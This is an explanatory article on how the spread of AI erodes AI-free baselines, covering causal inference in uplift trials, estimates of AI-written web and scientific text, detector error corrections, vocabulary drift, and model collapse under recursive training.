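# Losing AI-free baselines: measuring what AI does to people and data when little is left untouched by it

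## What an AI-free baseline is and what it is for

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, struggled to recruit experienced programmers for a trial measuring how much AI tools speed them up. The trial paid $50 an hour and let programmers pick their own tasks, but it barred them from using AI on about half of those tasks, chosen at random, and a growing share did not want to work that way. Those who stayed away were probably the ones who expect the most from AI, so METR judged its results an unreliable signal of the tools' current effect.

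METR was short of an AI-free baseline, which is a comparison group, dataset or performance record that AI has not influenced. Researchers use these baselines to judge what AI changes, and most claims about the effects of AI need one. To show that chatbots make students write worse essays, researchers have to know how the same students would write without chatbots. Claims that scientific prose is drifting towards the phrasing of language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) require some prose that no language model has shaped. As late as 2019, practically every programmer, essay and survey answer was an AI-free baseline, and nobody had to work to keep it that way.

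"Contamination" can mean the loss of AI-free baselines, which spoils measurements of the people and data around AI models. It can also mean that questions from a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) have leaked into a model's training data and inflated its score, which spoils measurements of the model itself.

### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians have a notation for "how the same students would write without chatbots", which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. For a programmer doing a task, Y(1) is the number of hours the task takes with AI, and Y(0) is the number it takes without. The treatment effect for that programmer is Y(1) − Y(0), so a negative number means AI saved time. If the programmer uses AI and finishes in five hours, then Y(1) is 5, and Y(0) is the counterfactual, the time the same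 person would have taken without AI. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Having a programmer repeat a task with the AI switched off shows how they would have done without AI only if the untreated result is the same whenever it is measured and earlier exposure does not alter later results. Holland gives flicking a light switch as an example where this works. If the light comes on, it is reasonable to assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. In another of his examples, a fourth-grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course cannot go back and spend that year on the old one. A programmer with three years of AI use looks more like the pupil than the light switch. *A First Course in Causal Inference* even counts one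 person before and after a treatment as two separate units, with four potential outcomes between them, two of which are never observed.

The usual way out is to give up on individuals and estimate an average, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E means the mean over everybody in the study. Some people supply the first mean and other people the second. Simply comparing users with non-users does not do it, though, because that comparison mixes two quantities:

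difference between users and non-users = average effect on the users + (users' mean Y(0) − non-users' mean Y(0))

The bracket is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if none of them had AI, and it can be large. The textbook simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment does harm on average, with an effect of about −0.5. If a doctor could foresee every patient's response and treated only those the treatment would not hurt, the treated patients would come out 2.17 ahead of the untreated ones. If the doctor assigned treatment by coin flip instead, the difference would be −0.55, close to the true effect. People who take up AI tools can't foresee their results as well as the first doctor could, but they have some idea of where the tools help them.

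Random assignment removes the bracketed term. A coin flip is unrelated to how fast anyone works, so the two groups have the same Y(0) on average, apart from chance differences. The results of the control group (the participants assigned to work without AI) can therefore stand in for the missing Y(0) of the others. This works only among people who agree to follow their assignment, and METR's trial had trouble getting that agreement.

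### Two assumptions that AI strains

Writing Y(1) and Y(0) requires two assumptions, which Rubin combined as the "stable unit treatment value assumption". The first is that the treatment is well defined, so each person has a single outcome with it and a single outcome without it. The second is that there is no interference, meaning that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome.

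*Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) illustrates the need for a well-defined treatment with a trial of cycling and weight loss. Everybody in the treatment group rides 30 miles a week, but unknown to the researcher, some ride on hills and others on the flat. Some people would lose weight only on the flat, where they go faster. For them, whether cycling works depends on the terrain, which nobody recorded, so "the effect of cycling" has no single value.

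AI products can change while researchers are planning or running a study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run uplift studies, which are trials, usually randomised, of how access to AI changes what people can do. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, saw a model refuse more requests after an update and could no longer access the earlier version. The effect of an update on a trial depends on who gets it. If every participant gets it at the same moment, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the result describes a product that changed over some months, not a particular model. If only some participants get it, people in the same treatment group receive different treatments.

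The control condition has hidden versions too, and this problem is worse for AI than for cycling. In Schwartz and colleagues' example, there was only one way of not cycling. Paskov and colleagues report that "no AI" in uplift studies can mean basic internet search, other software, or access to a human expert. These would give different values of Y(0). People in a control group always have some technology, and some of it used to be called AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers already had autocompletion before Copilot, an AI programming assistant.

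Vaccines are a familiar example of interference, since a person whose friends have flu shots is less likely to catch flu. With AI, interference happens wherever people share methods or work together, and Paskov and colleagues name classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. A student in the control group, for example, may use an outline that a classmate got from a chatbot. Let Y(0, p) be a person's outcome without AI when a share p of the people around them use it. A control group today measures Y(0, p) at today's p, and randomizing people within the study cannot recover Y(0, 0), the outcome in a world without AI.

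Control contamination occurs when members of the control group use AI themselves, directly or through AI-made material. One of the experts contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who do not get the drug usually have no way of obtaining it. People in the control group of an AI study can easily open a chatbot in a browser. Researchers can keep the groups apart by running a short study in a closed room, but they then learn less about how people use AI over months in ordinary life.

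### Groups, records and texts

A comparison group is one kind of AI-free baseline. Researchers observe people with and without AI over the same period, so that everything else going on affects both groups.

A record of how people perform without AI allows comparisons across time. METR, for instance, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs without AI. The essay *Cyborg evals* argues that such timings are now nearly impossible to collect for software, because programmers have grown used to AI and would be slower without it than they once were. In its hypothetical example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 takes them 20 today, so the same model would get credit for completing 20 hours of human work instead of 8. The essay doesn't measure how much slower programmers have become, but any slowdown would make models look more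 capable than they would have looked before.

The remaining kind is a body of human-made data, such as archived web pages, survey answers, or the past decisions of doctors and judges. Researchers use it to see how people write, think or decide when no model is involved, and AI companies use it to train models. Old data of this kind remains usable as AI spreads, but the supply of new data that anyone can trust to be human-made runs out.

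### Degrees of "AI-free"

"Without AI" can describe a person's whole life or only the last forty minutes, so studies that use the phrase may differ a good deal in how much exposure to AI they rule out.

| Sense of "AI-free" | Typical case | What AI may still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | Somebody who has not used AI or felt its effects | Nothing, but such people are scarce and unusual |
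| Exposed, now abstaining | A daily user who gives up chatbots for a month | Skills, habits and expectations from before |
| Not using AI on this task | A programmer whom a trial assigns to work unaided today | All of that, plus whatever they learned from AI yesterday |
| Produced before ChatGPT | A web page from 2021 | Almost nothing, but the page is out of date |

The usual dividing line for text is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) use this date to separate newer web pages from older ones in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The line is a convention, since text generators were on sale earlier, though far fewer people used them.

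People have no such date, because they took up AI at different times and many never did. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tracks US employees, found in August 2026 that 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that only 21% used it even occasionally in 2023, when Gallup began asking. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them every day. In 2024, the share using chatbots was 33%, based on a slightly different question.

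The baseline is much smaller than the half of the population that does not use chatbots. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. So at most 30% can say they avoid both chatbots and summaries, and the true share may be well below that. Even these people read web pages and emails that other people wrote with AI.

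Non-users also differ from users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, so a sample of non-users will skew older. Use also varies by industry, and Gallup puts daily AI use at 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. Researchers most want non-users in programming, but they are hardest to find there and easiest to find in jobs where AI has so far made the least difference.

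### Compared with what?

Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. "The effect of AI" is therefore incomplete without a comparison, and it can refer to several estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including what it compares AI use with.

The amount of time AI appears to save can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that fixing a certain bug took a programmer ten hours in 2022, with the search engines, help forums and autocompletion of the time. In 2026 the same programmer needs twelve hours without AI, being out of practice, six hours with last year's model, and five with the newest one. The newest model then saves seven hours compared with using no AI, five compared with the tools of 2022, and one compared with last year's model. All three figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. An employer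 wondering whether to ban AI tomorrow needs the first, an economist asking what AI has added since 2022 needs the second, and a company deciding whether its new model changes much needs the third.

Each estimand also needs different evidence. A trial with a control group can estimate the effect of AI compared with no AI, for people as they are now. No trial can estimate the effect of AI compared with the tools of 2022, because researchers can provide the old software but can't recreate the programmers of 2022 or their forums. That estimate depends on old records. Comparing a new model with last year's doesn't require an AI-free baseline, which is why *Cyborg evals* recommends comparing a group given the current model with a group given the next one.

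The drawback is that small yearly differences can hide a large total effect. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. In principle the yearly differences add up to the total effect, since each model is the new one in one comparison and the old one in the next. But the sum is correct only if people do as well with a model when it is the old one as they did when it was new, which may not be true if they have changed in between. The series must also begin with a comparison against no AI.

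### Low-background steel

People who worry about losing AI-free baselines often compare it to the radioactive contamination of steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosions, in 1945, the air carried radioactive traces that ended up in the metal. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors sought older steel, some of it from German warships that their crews had sunk at Scapa Flow after the First World War. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, people began to compare text from before 2022 to this older steel, and to archive it. *Cyborg evals* extends the comparison from text to people, describing modern software engineers as "radioactive."

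The comparison works well for how contamination spreads, since a steelworks could not avoid using contaminated air, but poorly for what happens next. Most atmospheric nuclear testing stopped after a treaty in 1963. The radiation it had added peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts a year, on top of 2.40 from natural sources, and had fallen to 0.005 by 2008. New steel is now clean enough for all but the most delicate instruments. AI use, however, is still rising in both the Gallup and the Pew figures, and AI-written text does not decay. Old steel also works as well as it ever did, whereas an essay from 2021 does not show how people write in 2026. If any effect of AI fades as the radiation did, it may be the effect on people, since a programmer who gives up AI could recover some of their old speed without it.

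## How much writing is now AI-made, and how anyone can tell

Nothing in a text reliably shows who or what wrote it, so researchers estimate from the wording how much of a collection is AI-made. One way is to run a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, on every document and count how many it flags. Word-frequency methods compare how often certain words appear in the whole collection with how often they would have appeared if the trend from before ChatGPT had continued. These methods don't judge individual documents.

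Some detectors are language models trained on texts labelled as human or AI, such as Open Pangram, which the company Pangram released for research. Another detector, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text.

Both methods need older human text. Researchers measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on pages from before ChatGPT, and they need several years of text written only by people to project a word's frequency. The AI-free baseline for text is the archive up to 2022, and the estimates are sound only if people in 2026 still write much as they did then.

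### Old pages and new pages

For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on 490,000 English web pages. They drew 10,000 at random from each of 49 snapshots that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, took between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and they counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing significant signs of AI writing or editing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of all pages reached that score, as did 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

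Both figures can be right, because a snapshot includes older pages still online, such as those from 2015, before chatbots could have written them. The 10% covers everything a reader or an AI company's crawler would find on the web, while the 35% covers only what people have been adding to it. If the detector flags 35% of newer pages and wrongly flags 1% of older ones, an overall rate of 10% implies that a little over a quarter of the pages are newer.

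Nobody can check that last figure, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. Bestvater and colleagues acknowledge that those pages are not a random subset. News stories and blog posts probably carry dates more often than a plumber's home page, and may also be more likely to be written by a chatbot. If half the pages in the snapshot were newer, the AI share among all newer pages would be only 19%.

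*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The researchers sampled pages from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, and used the date the archive first saved each page instead of a publication date. Their 33 monthly samples run from August 2022 to May 2025. From each page they took the longest paragraph, provided it was in English and had at least 100 words.

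This result agrees with Pew's 35%, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. The samples are about a year apart, both teams used Pangram detectors, and one study, but not the other, would count an old page as new if the Internet Archive discovered it late.

Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram v3 after testing it against three other detectors. Binoculars flagged every AI text in plain form but only 88.6% of the same texts inside a web page's code. DivEye mostly failed outside English, and Desklib did better, though not in every language. Pangram v3 was the most consistent, but some of the tests were small, with 20 AI texts and 20 human ones for each range of lengths. It also failed to detect text from the two oldest models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. Dolezal and colleagues consider this unimportant because few people used such models. But a near-zero reading for early 2022 is poor evidence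 that the web was free of AI text, since the detector would have missed much of what there was.

Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, ran three AI detectors on 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). The share that was mostly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite's previous study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), used a single detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. Its estimates were on average 3.3 percentage points higher than the 2026 study's.

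Half of new articles is well below one early forecast. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios's *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite's two-way split also obscures mixed human and AI work. A person may use AI to outline, draft or edit an article, as Axios's *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, but Graphite counts the article as AI-generated only if most of the text looks AI-written or AI-assisted.

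The largest study is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026). They scored 5.1 million pages for AI text and corrected for detector error. The pages were in all languages and came from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from August 2026. They estimate that 24% of all pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, as did 33% of the pages written entirely in English.

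That is over three times Pew's figure for English, although both teams used the same archive and detector. Part of the difference comes from which text and pages they kept. Pew kept whatever text a page contained, while Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They also added an allowance for AI text that the detector misses. They calculate that without the stripping, the detector would flag between 13% and 19% of English pages, which is still more than 10%. The two teams also set the detector's cut-off differently, which may explain some of the rest.

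| Study | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026, mostly AI | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
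| Visokay and colleagues | The same, only pages entirely in English | 33% |

Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025. Graphite's plateau is consistent with continued growth, because if half of all new articles are AI-made every year, the AI share of everything online still rises as new articles accumulate. It is harder to explain why growth would speed up during a plateau, unless AI is still spreading among pages that are not articles, such as shop listings and company sites.

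AI text is also unevenly spread. In August 2026 it was on about 30% of .com pages but only 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was on 12% of pages from the few hundred most central sites in the web's network of links, and 27% of pages from the least connected sites, which belong to dog walkers, roofers and hair salons. So a researcher looking for recent human text is more likely to find it on a university's website than on a small firm's.

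Newspapers and Wikipedia had lower shares of AI-made writing than new web pages when last measured, though the figures are getting old. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local papers. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) found significant AI content in as many as 5% of 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024.

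### Correcting for detector error

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it correctly flags. The share of documents that it flags is therefore

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

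The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share of AI-written pages by adjusting the share a detector flags for the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and catches 90% of the AI-written ones. If it also wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the true share is 0.09 / 0.89, or about 10.1%, because the missed AI pages and the false alarms nearly cancel out. If it wrongly flags 3%, the true share is 0.07 / 0.87, or about 8.0%. Two more false alarms per hundred human pages therefore lower the estimate by about a fifth. The effect is much smaller where AI text is common. If the detector flags 50% of pages, the same change lowers the estimate only from 55% to 54%.

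It is hard to know which error rates to put in. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. At that cut-off, it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages mixing English with another language. It flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages. False alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than to the writing. Pew used the same detector with its own cut-off and text, and it flagged about 1% of old pages.

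Sensitivity varies just as much. Open Pangram caught 94% of the texts people had written with AI in one collection, but only 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts in another, most of them from 2023-era models. With a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 1%, the 10% of texts flagged in the example implies an estimated AI-generated share of 12.7%.

Treating every flag on an old page as a false alarm assumes that people wrote all of those pages. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a more accurate commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from before 2022. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This makes it unlikely that Open Pangram had found much real AI text. But Dolezal and colleagues found that version 3 of Pangram misses text from older models, and if Pangram 4 does too, it would have missed any such text in these pages. Any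 AI text in the old pages would make the correction too large and the estimate for 2026 too low.

Correcting a total also does not show which flagged documents are mistakes. If the illustrative detector, with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false positive rate, checks 1,000 documents of which 100 are AI-made, it flags 90 of those and 27 human ones, so 23% of its flags are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-made, it flags 18 of them and about 29 human ones, so most of its flags are wrong. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and a detector's score cannot establish whether that is true.

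### Surplus words in scientific papers

Word-frequency methods have been most useful for scientific papers, where a large archive and a fairly stable style make trends easy to project. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) identified 379 words of style rather than content that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts, from rare ones such as "delves" to ordinary ones such as "potential" and "these". Using the same reasoning by which epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic, the paper concluded from the surplus that at least 14% of 2024 abstracts were written with help from AI.

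Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, have since improved the method and applied it to the full text of 1.2 million papers. They fit a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extend it to predict later frequencies. The line predicts that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain "these", but 50% did. The 17-point difference is a lower bound on the share of AI-edited abstracts, like the one the earlier study reported. The true share is higher because some AI-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

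The better calculation applies the same correction used for detectors. It treats the word "these" as a crude detector with a false positive rate of 33%, because that many human abstracts would contain the word. Its sensitivity, the share of AI-edited abstracts that contain the word, is unknown but cannot exceed 100%. Assuming 100% gives the smallest possible share of AI-edited abstracts, (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%.

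Holzwarth and colleagues look for any word from a large set instead of a single word. Almost every AI-edited paper contains at least one of these words, so assuming 100% sensitivity is nearly correct, and the lower bound is close to the real figure. In simulated collections where they knew the real figure, their estimates were within two percentage points of it. By this measure, authors used AI for at least some of the text in 52% of papers from 2024 and 89% of papers from December 2025.

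A paper counts toward the 89% if AI polished even one paragraph, so the figure does not mean that AI wrote nine papers in ten. Longer texts are also more likely to count. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The share also depends heavily on the authors' first language. Over the whole of 2025, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Discarding AI-assisted papers to build a human-only collection would therefore disproportionately exclude authors who write English as a second language.

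Other methods give lower figures. Holzwarth and colleagues put the share at 77% for 2025, but they cite a 2026 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that put it at 57%. They argue that the 57% figure is too low because the study assumes that human and AI writing never use the marker words at the same rate. Other researchers have a model write sample texts and measure how far real abstracts have moved towards them, but the result depends on the model and the prompt. Two teams that did this for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%.

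Surveys offer a check that does not depend on word counts. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing. The share of papers written with AI help could be higher, since most biomedical papers have several authors and only one of them needs to have used it.

### When people start to sound like AI

All these calculations depend on the assumption that unassisted human writing stays the same or continues its old trend. But people who read AI text every day may pick up its vocabulary, so that their unaided prose starts to resemble AI output.

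Written text is poor evidence of whether people are picking up words from chatbots, because a word like "meticulous" may have come straight from a chatbot. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. But academics often script their talks, perhaps with a chatbot's help, so some of the words in the talks may also have come from a chatbot.

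Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied podcasts and have since extended their data to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that had at least two speakers and that an audio classifier judged unscripted. To find words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, they had OpenAI's models edit thousands of older human texts and compared the edited versions with the originals. "Delve" was at or near the top of the resulting list.

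To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they used a synthetic control. This is a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, chosen to match the trend in "delve" before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts.

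Words come in and out of fashion without AI, but three checks suggest that this rise was not an ordinary fashion. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared at each of 28 earlier dates, and the words ChatGPT prefers showed no average rise after any of them. The rise was also largest for the words ChatGPT favours most. Among the top 36 words, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, while only two became clearly rarer. Finally, the words have no topic in common that could explain their timing. "Vaccine" rose and fell with the pandemic, but no event in the news gave people more reason to say "boast" or "meticulous".

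An experiment with 496 people showed that a chatbot can have this effect directly. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Human conversation partners influence each other's words to a similar degree. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for days.

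The evidence that ChatGPT shifted the use of this group of words is therefore good, at least for its first 18 months, but it is weaker for any single word. The podcasts also don't show whether speakers got "delve" from a chatbot or from their colleagues' language, which would be interference.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, by which time newspapers and social media had made it notorious as a sign of AI. In the last six months of the data, it was 35% below its synthetic control in podcasts of all kinds. OpenAI's newer models also rarely use it. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, has stayed high. So human language can drift towards AI usage on some words and away from it on others, and the words AI uses most distinctively change with each model.

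### What drift does to the estimates

If people write more like AI, a detector flags more of their work, and a false positive rate from before 2022 becomes too low. In the worked example, an observed share of 10% meant a true share of 10.1% with the old rate of 1%. If drift has raised the rate to 3%, the true share is 8.0%. No one can detect this change from the flags alone, because more AI pages and more AI-sounding human pages both increase the number of flags.

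Visokay and colleagues' main model lets the detector's error rates change once, after 2021. When they let the false positive rate change gradually in a trial run, the estimated AI share at the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed, and they could not tell from the data which amount was right. The growth itself is not in doubt, because a version in which the true share stayed constant and the whole rise came from a one-off change in the detectors fitted the data far worse. But the estimated level for 2026 depends partly on an assumption about how little human writing has changed.

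Surplus-word estimates have the same weakness, and small changes in how people write can shift them a lot. In one analysis, Holzwarth and colleagues found that 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed set, up from 83% in 2022, and estimated from this that 68% of papers had AI help. That estimate implies that about 84% of papers would have contained such a word without AI. If authors had picked up enough of the vocabulary to raise this to 90% by themselves, the estimate would fall by 18 points, to 50%. If authors have been avoiding the words instead, the estimate is too low. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be smaller than the effect of AI editing, but concede that extending the old trend becomes less reliable every year.

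The obvious remedy is to measure false positives on new human writing, which means watching people write. Visokay and colleagues used one such collection of 95 texts by people recruited to write without AI. That is far too few, because a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about one of them and a detector with a 3% rate about three, a difference that could easily be chance. A few thousand such texts a year, in the genres being measured, would let researchers update the correction.

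Even then, the new texts would come from writers who, like everybody else, have read AI text. Those texts would be the right baseline for counting AI-made pages, but only the old trend can show how people would write if chatbots did not exist.

One well-known record of word use, wordfreq, is no longer updated. It is a free programming library for looking up how common a word is in any of several dozen languages. Its figures are a snapshot of usage up to about 2021 and will probably never change again, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, so they still show how common a word like "meticulous" was before ChatGPT. Its maintainer, Robyn Speer, gave two reasons for stopping in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* (2024). AI text had mixed into the web pages that the project counted, so Speer no longer had a reasonable way to collect reliable figures. Collecting large amounts of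 text also used to bother few people, but the tools for doing so now mostly serve to train generative AI, and Speer did not want to work on anything that people could mistake for that.

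## Model collapse: how errors build up when models train on model output

Speer could stop updating wordfreq, but companies that train language models keep collecting web text, and earlier models generated a growing share of it. A model trained on this text picks up some of its predecessors' errors and adds its own, and its output may end up in the training data of later models. When models train repeatedly on model output, they can lose accuracy and variety, which is called model collapse. The AI-free baseline at risk is the human-made data that keeps a model's output close to how people write.

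### One turn of the loop

The process starts when developers fit a model to human data, adjusting the model until it gives high probability to data of that kind. They then sample from the model to generate a new dataset, usually as large as the original, and fit a second model to it. That completes one generation, and the second model's output can train a third.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, allow each new dataset to mix original data, the previous generation's data and new model output. Their mathematical results concern the worst case, in which only the first model trains on human data and each later model trains only on its predecessor's output. AI companies do not discard their old data like this.

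They name three sources of error. The main one is that samples are finite. Even ten million random draws from a bell curve centred on 0 gave them an estimated centre of about 0.00025, and the next generation is trained on data drawn from a curve centred there instead of on 0.

Another source of error is limited expressiveness, which means no setting of the model can match the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks may put its peak in the gap between them. By itself, this error happens only once, because a second bell curve can match the first perfectly. The last source is imperfect training, because the learning procedure may miss the best available settings even with unlimited data. These errors can offset or reinforce each other. A more expressive model can fit the real pattern more closely, but it can also fit the random variation in a particular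 sample.

### A bell curve that narrows

Finite samples are enough to cause collapse. The simplest example is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². We draw n numbers from it and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new mean is the sample average x̄, and the new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from x̄.

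That variance tends to be too small. The fit measures distances from x̄, which by construction sits in the middle of the sample, and not from μ, which usually lies a little to one side. The exact relation is

average of (x − x̄)² = average of (x − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

Over many samples, the first term on the right averages σ² and the second averages σ²/n, so the expected new variance is

σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) σ²

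Each generation multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after k generations it is (1 − 1/n)^k σ². With n = 100, the variance falls by 1% per generation on average. About 37% of it is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. With a million numbers per generation, the first 100 generations would remove only 0.01% of the variance.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) show in *Lost in Retraining* that repeated maximum-likelihood fitting leads to collapse in exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve.

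### Why an unbiased estimate does not help

The standard correction for the shortfall is to divide by n − 1 instead of n when averaging the squared distances. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that it equals σ² on average, so the expected variance stays the same from one model to the next. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every sequence of models.

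Both statements hold because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and the average of many products can differ greatly from a typical product. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, which averages 1. After one of each, a run has 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting variance, and after ten of each it has under 6%. About one run in a million gets 1.5 twenty times in a row and ends with more than 3,000 times its starting variance. Rare runs like this keep the average variance at its starting value, even though the variance shrinks in most runs.

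With n = 100 the factors lie much closer to 1, so a typical run loses variance more slowly. Even with the correction, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, though roughly a quarter of runs have more than they started with. After 1,000 generations the median run has 0.004% left, and only about 1% of runs are above their starting point. Without the correction, the median run keeps about 13% after 100 generations, well below the average of 37%. A run that has narrowed can't easily recover, because the numbers in its next sample lie close together.

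*Simulating 'tail Collapse' in R* explains this another way. The square root of an unbiased variance estimate is, on average, lower than the true standard deviation. The expected standard deviation therefore falls each generation even though the expected variance stays the same.

For AI training, the typical run matters more than the average across runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that developers train one sequence of large models and can't afford to average over many. *Context Collapse* (2026) also argues that individual runs are more informative than averages over them. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before a bell curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples each generation trains on, which is reassuring because real training sets are enormous.

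### How rare cases disappear

Large samples preserve the overall spread of a distribution better than they preserve its rare cases. A very simple language model could count how often each word occurs in its training data and then produce words at random with the same frequencies. A word with probability p is missing from a sample of n words with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the word appears once on average, but the chance that it never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

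If the word is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it cannot appear in any later sample. A word that survives the first generation faces the same risk in the next. By the tenth generation, there is about an 84% chance that the word has disappeared.

Suresh and colleagues found that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, a word that occurred 100 times in a large original text has only about a 14% chance of disappearing within 100 generations.

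Shumailov and colleagues show that each run ends with a single word, and that a word's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. The word with a starting probability of 0.001 therefore eventually vanishes in 999 runs out of 1,000 and is the only word left in the remaining run. The average is misleading here too, because the word's average frequency across many runs stays at 0.001.

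That final state is too far off to be a practical worry. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the expected time to reach it grows with the amount and variety of data. They find that at the scale of all public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

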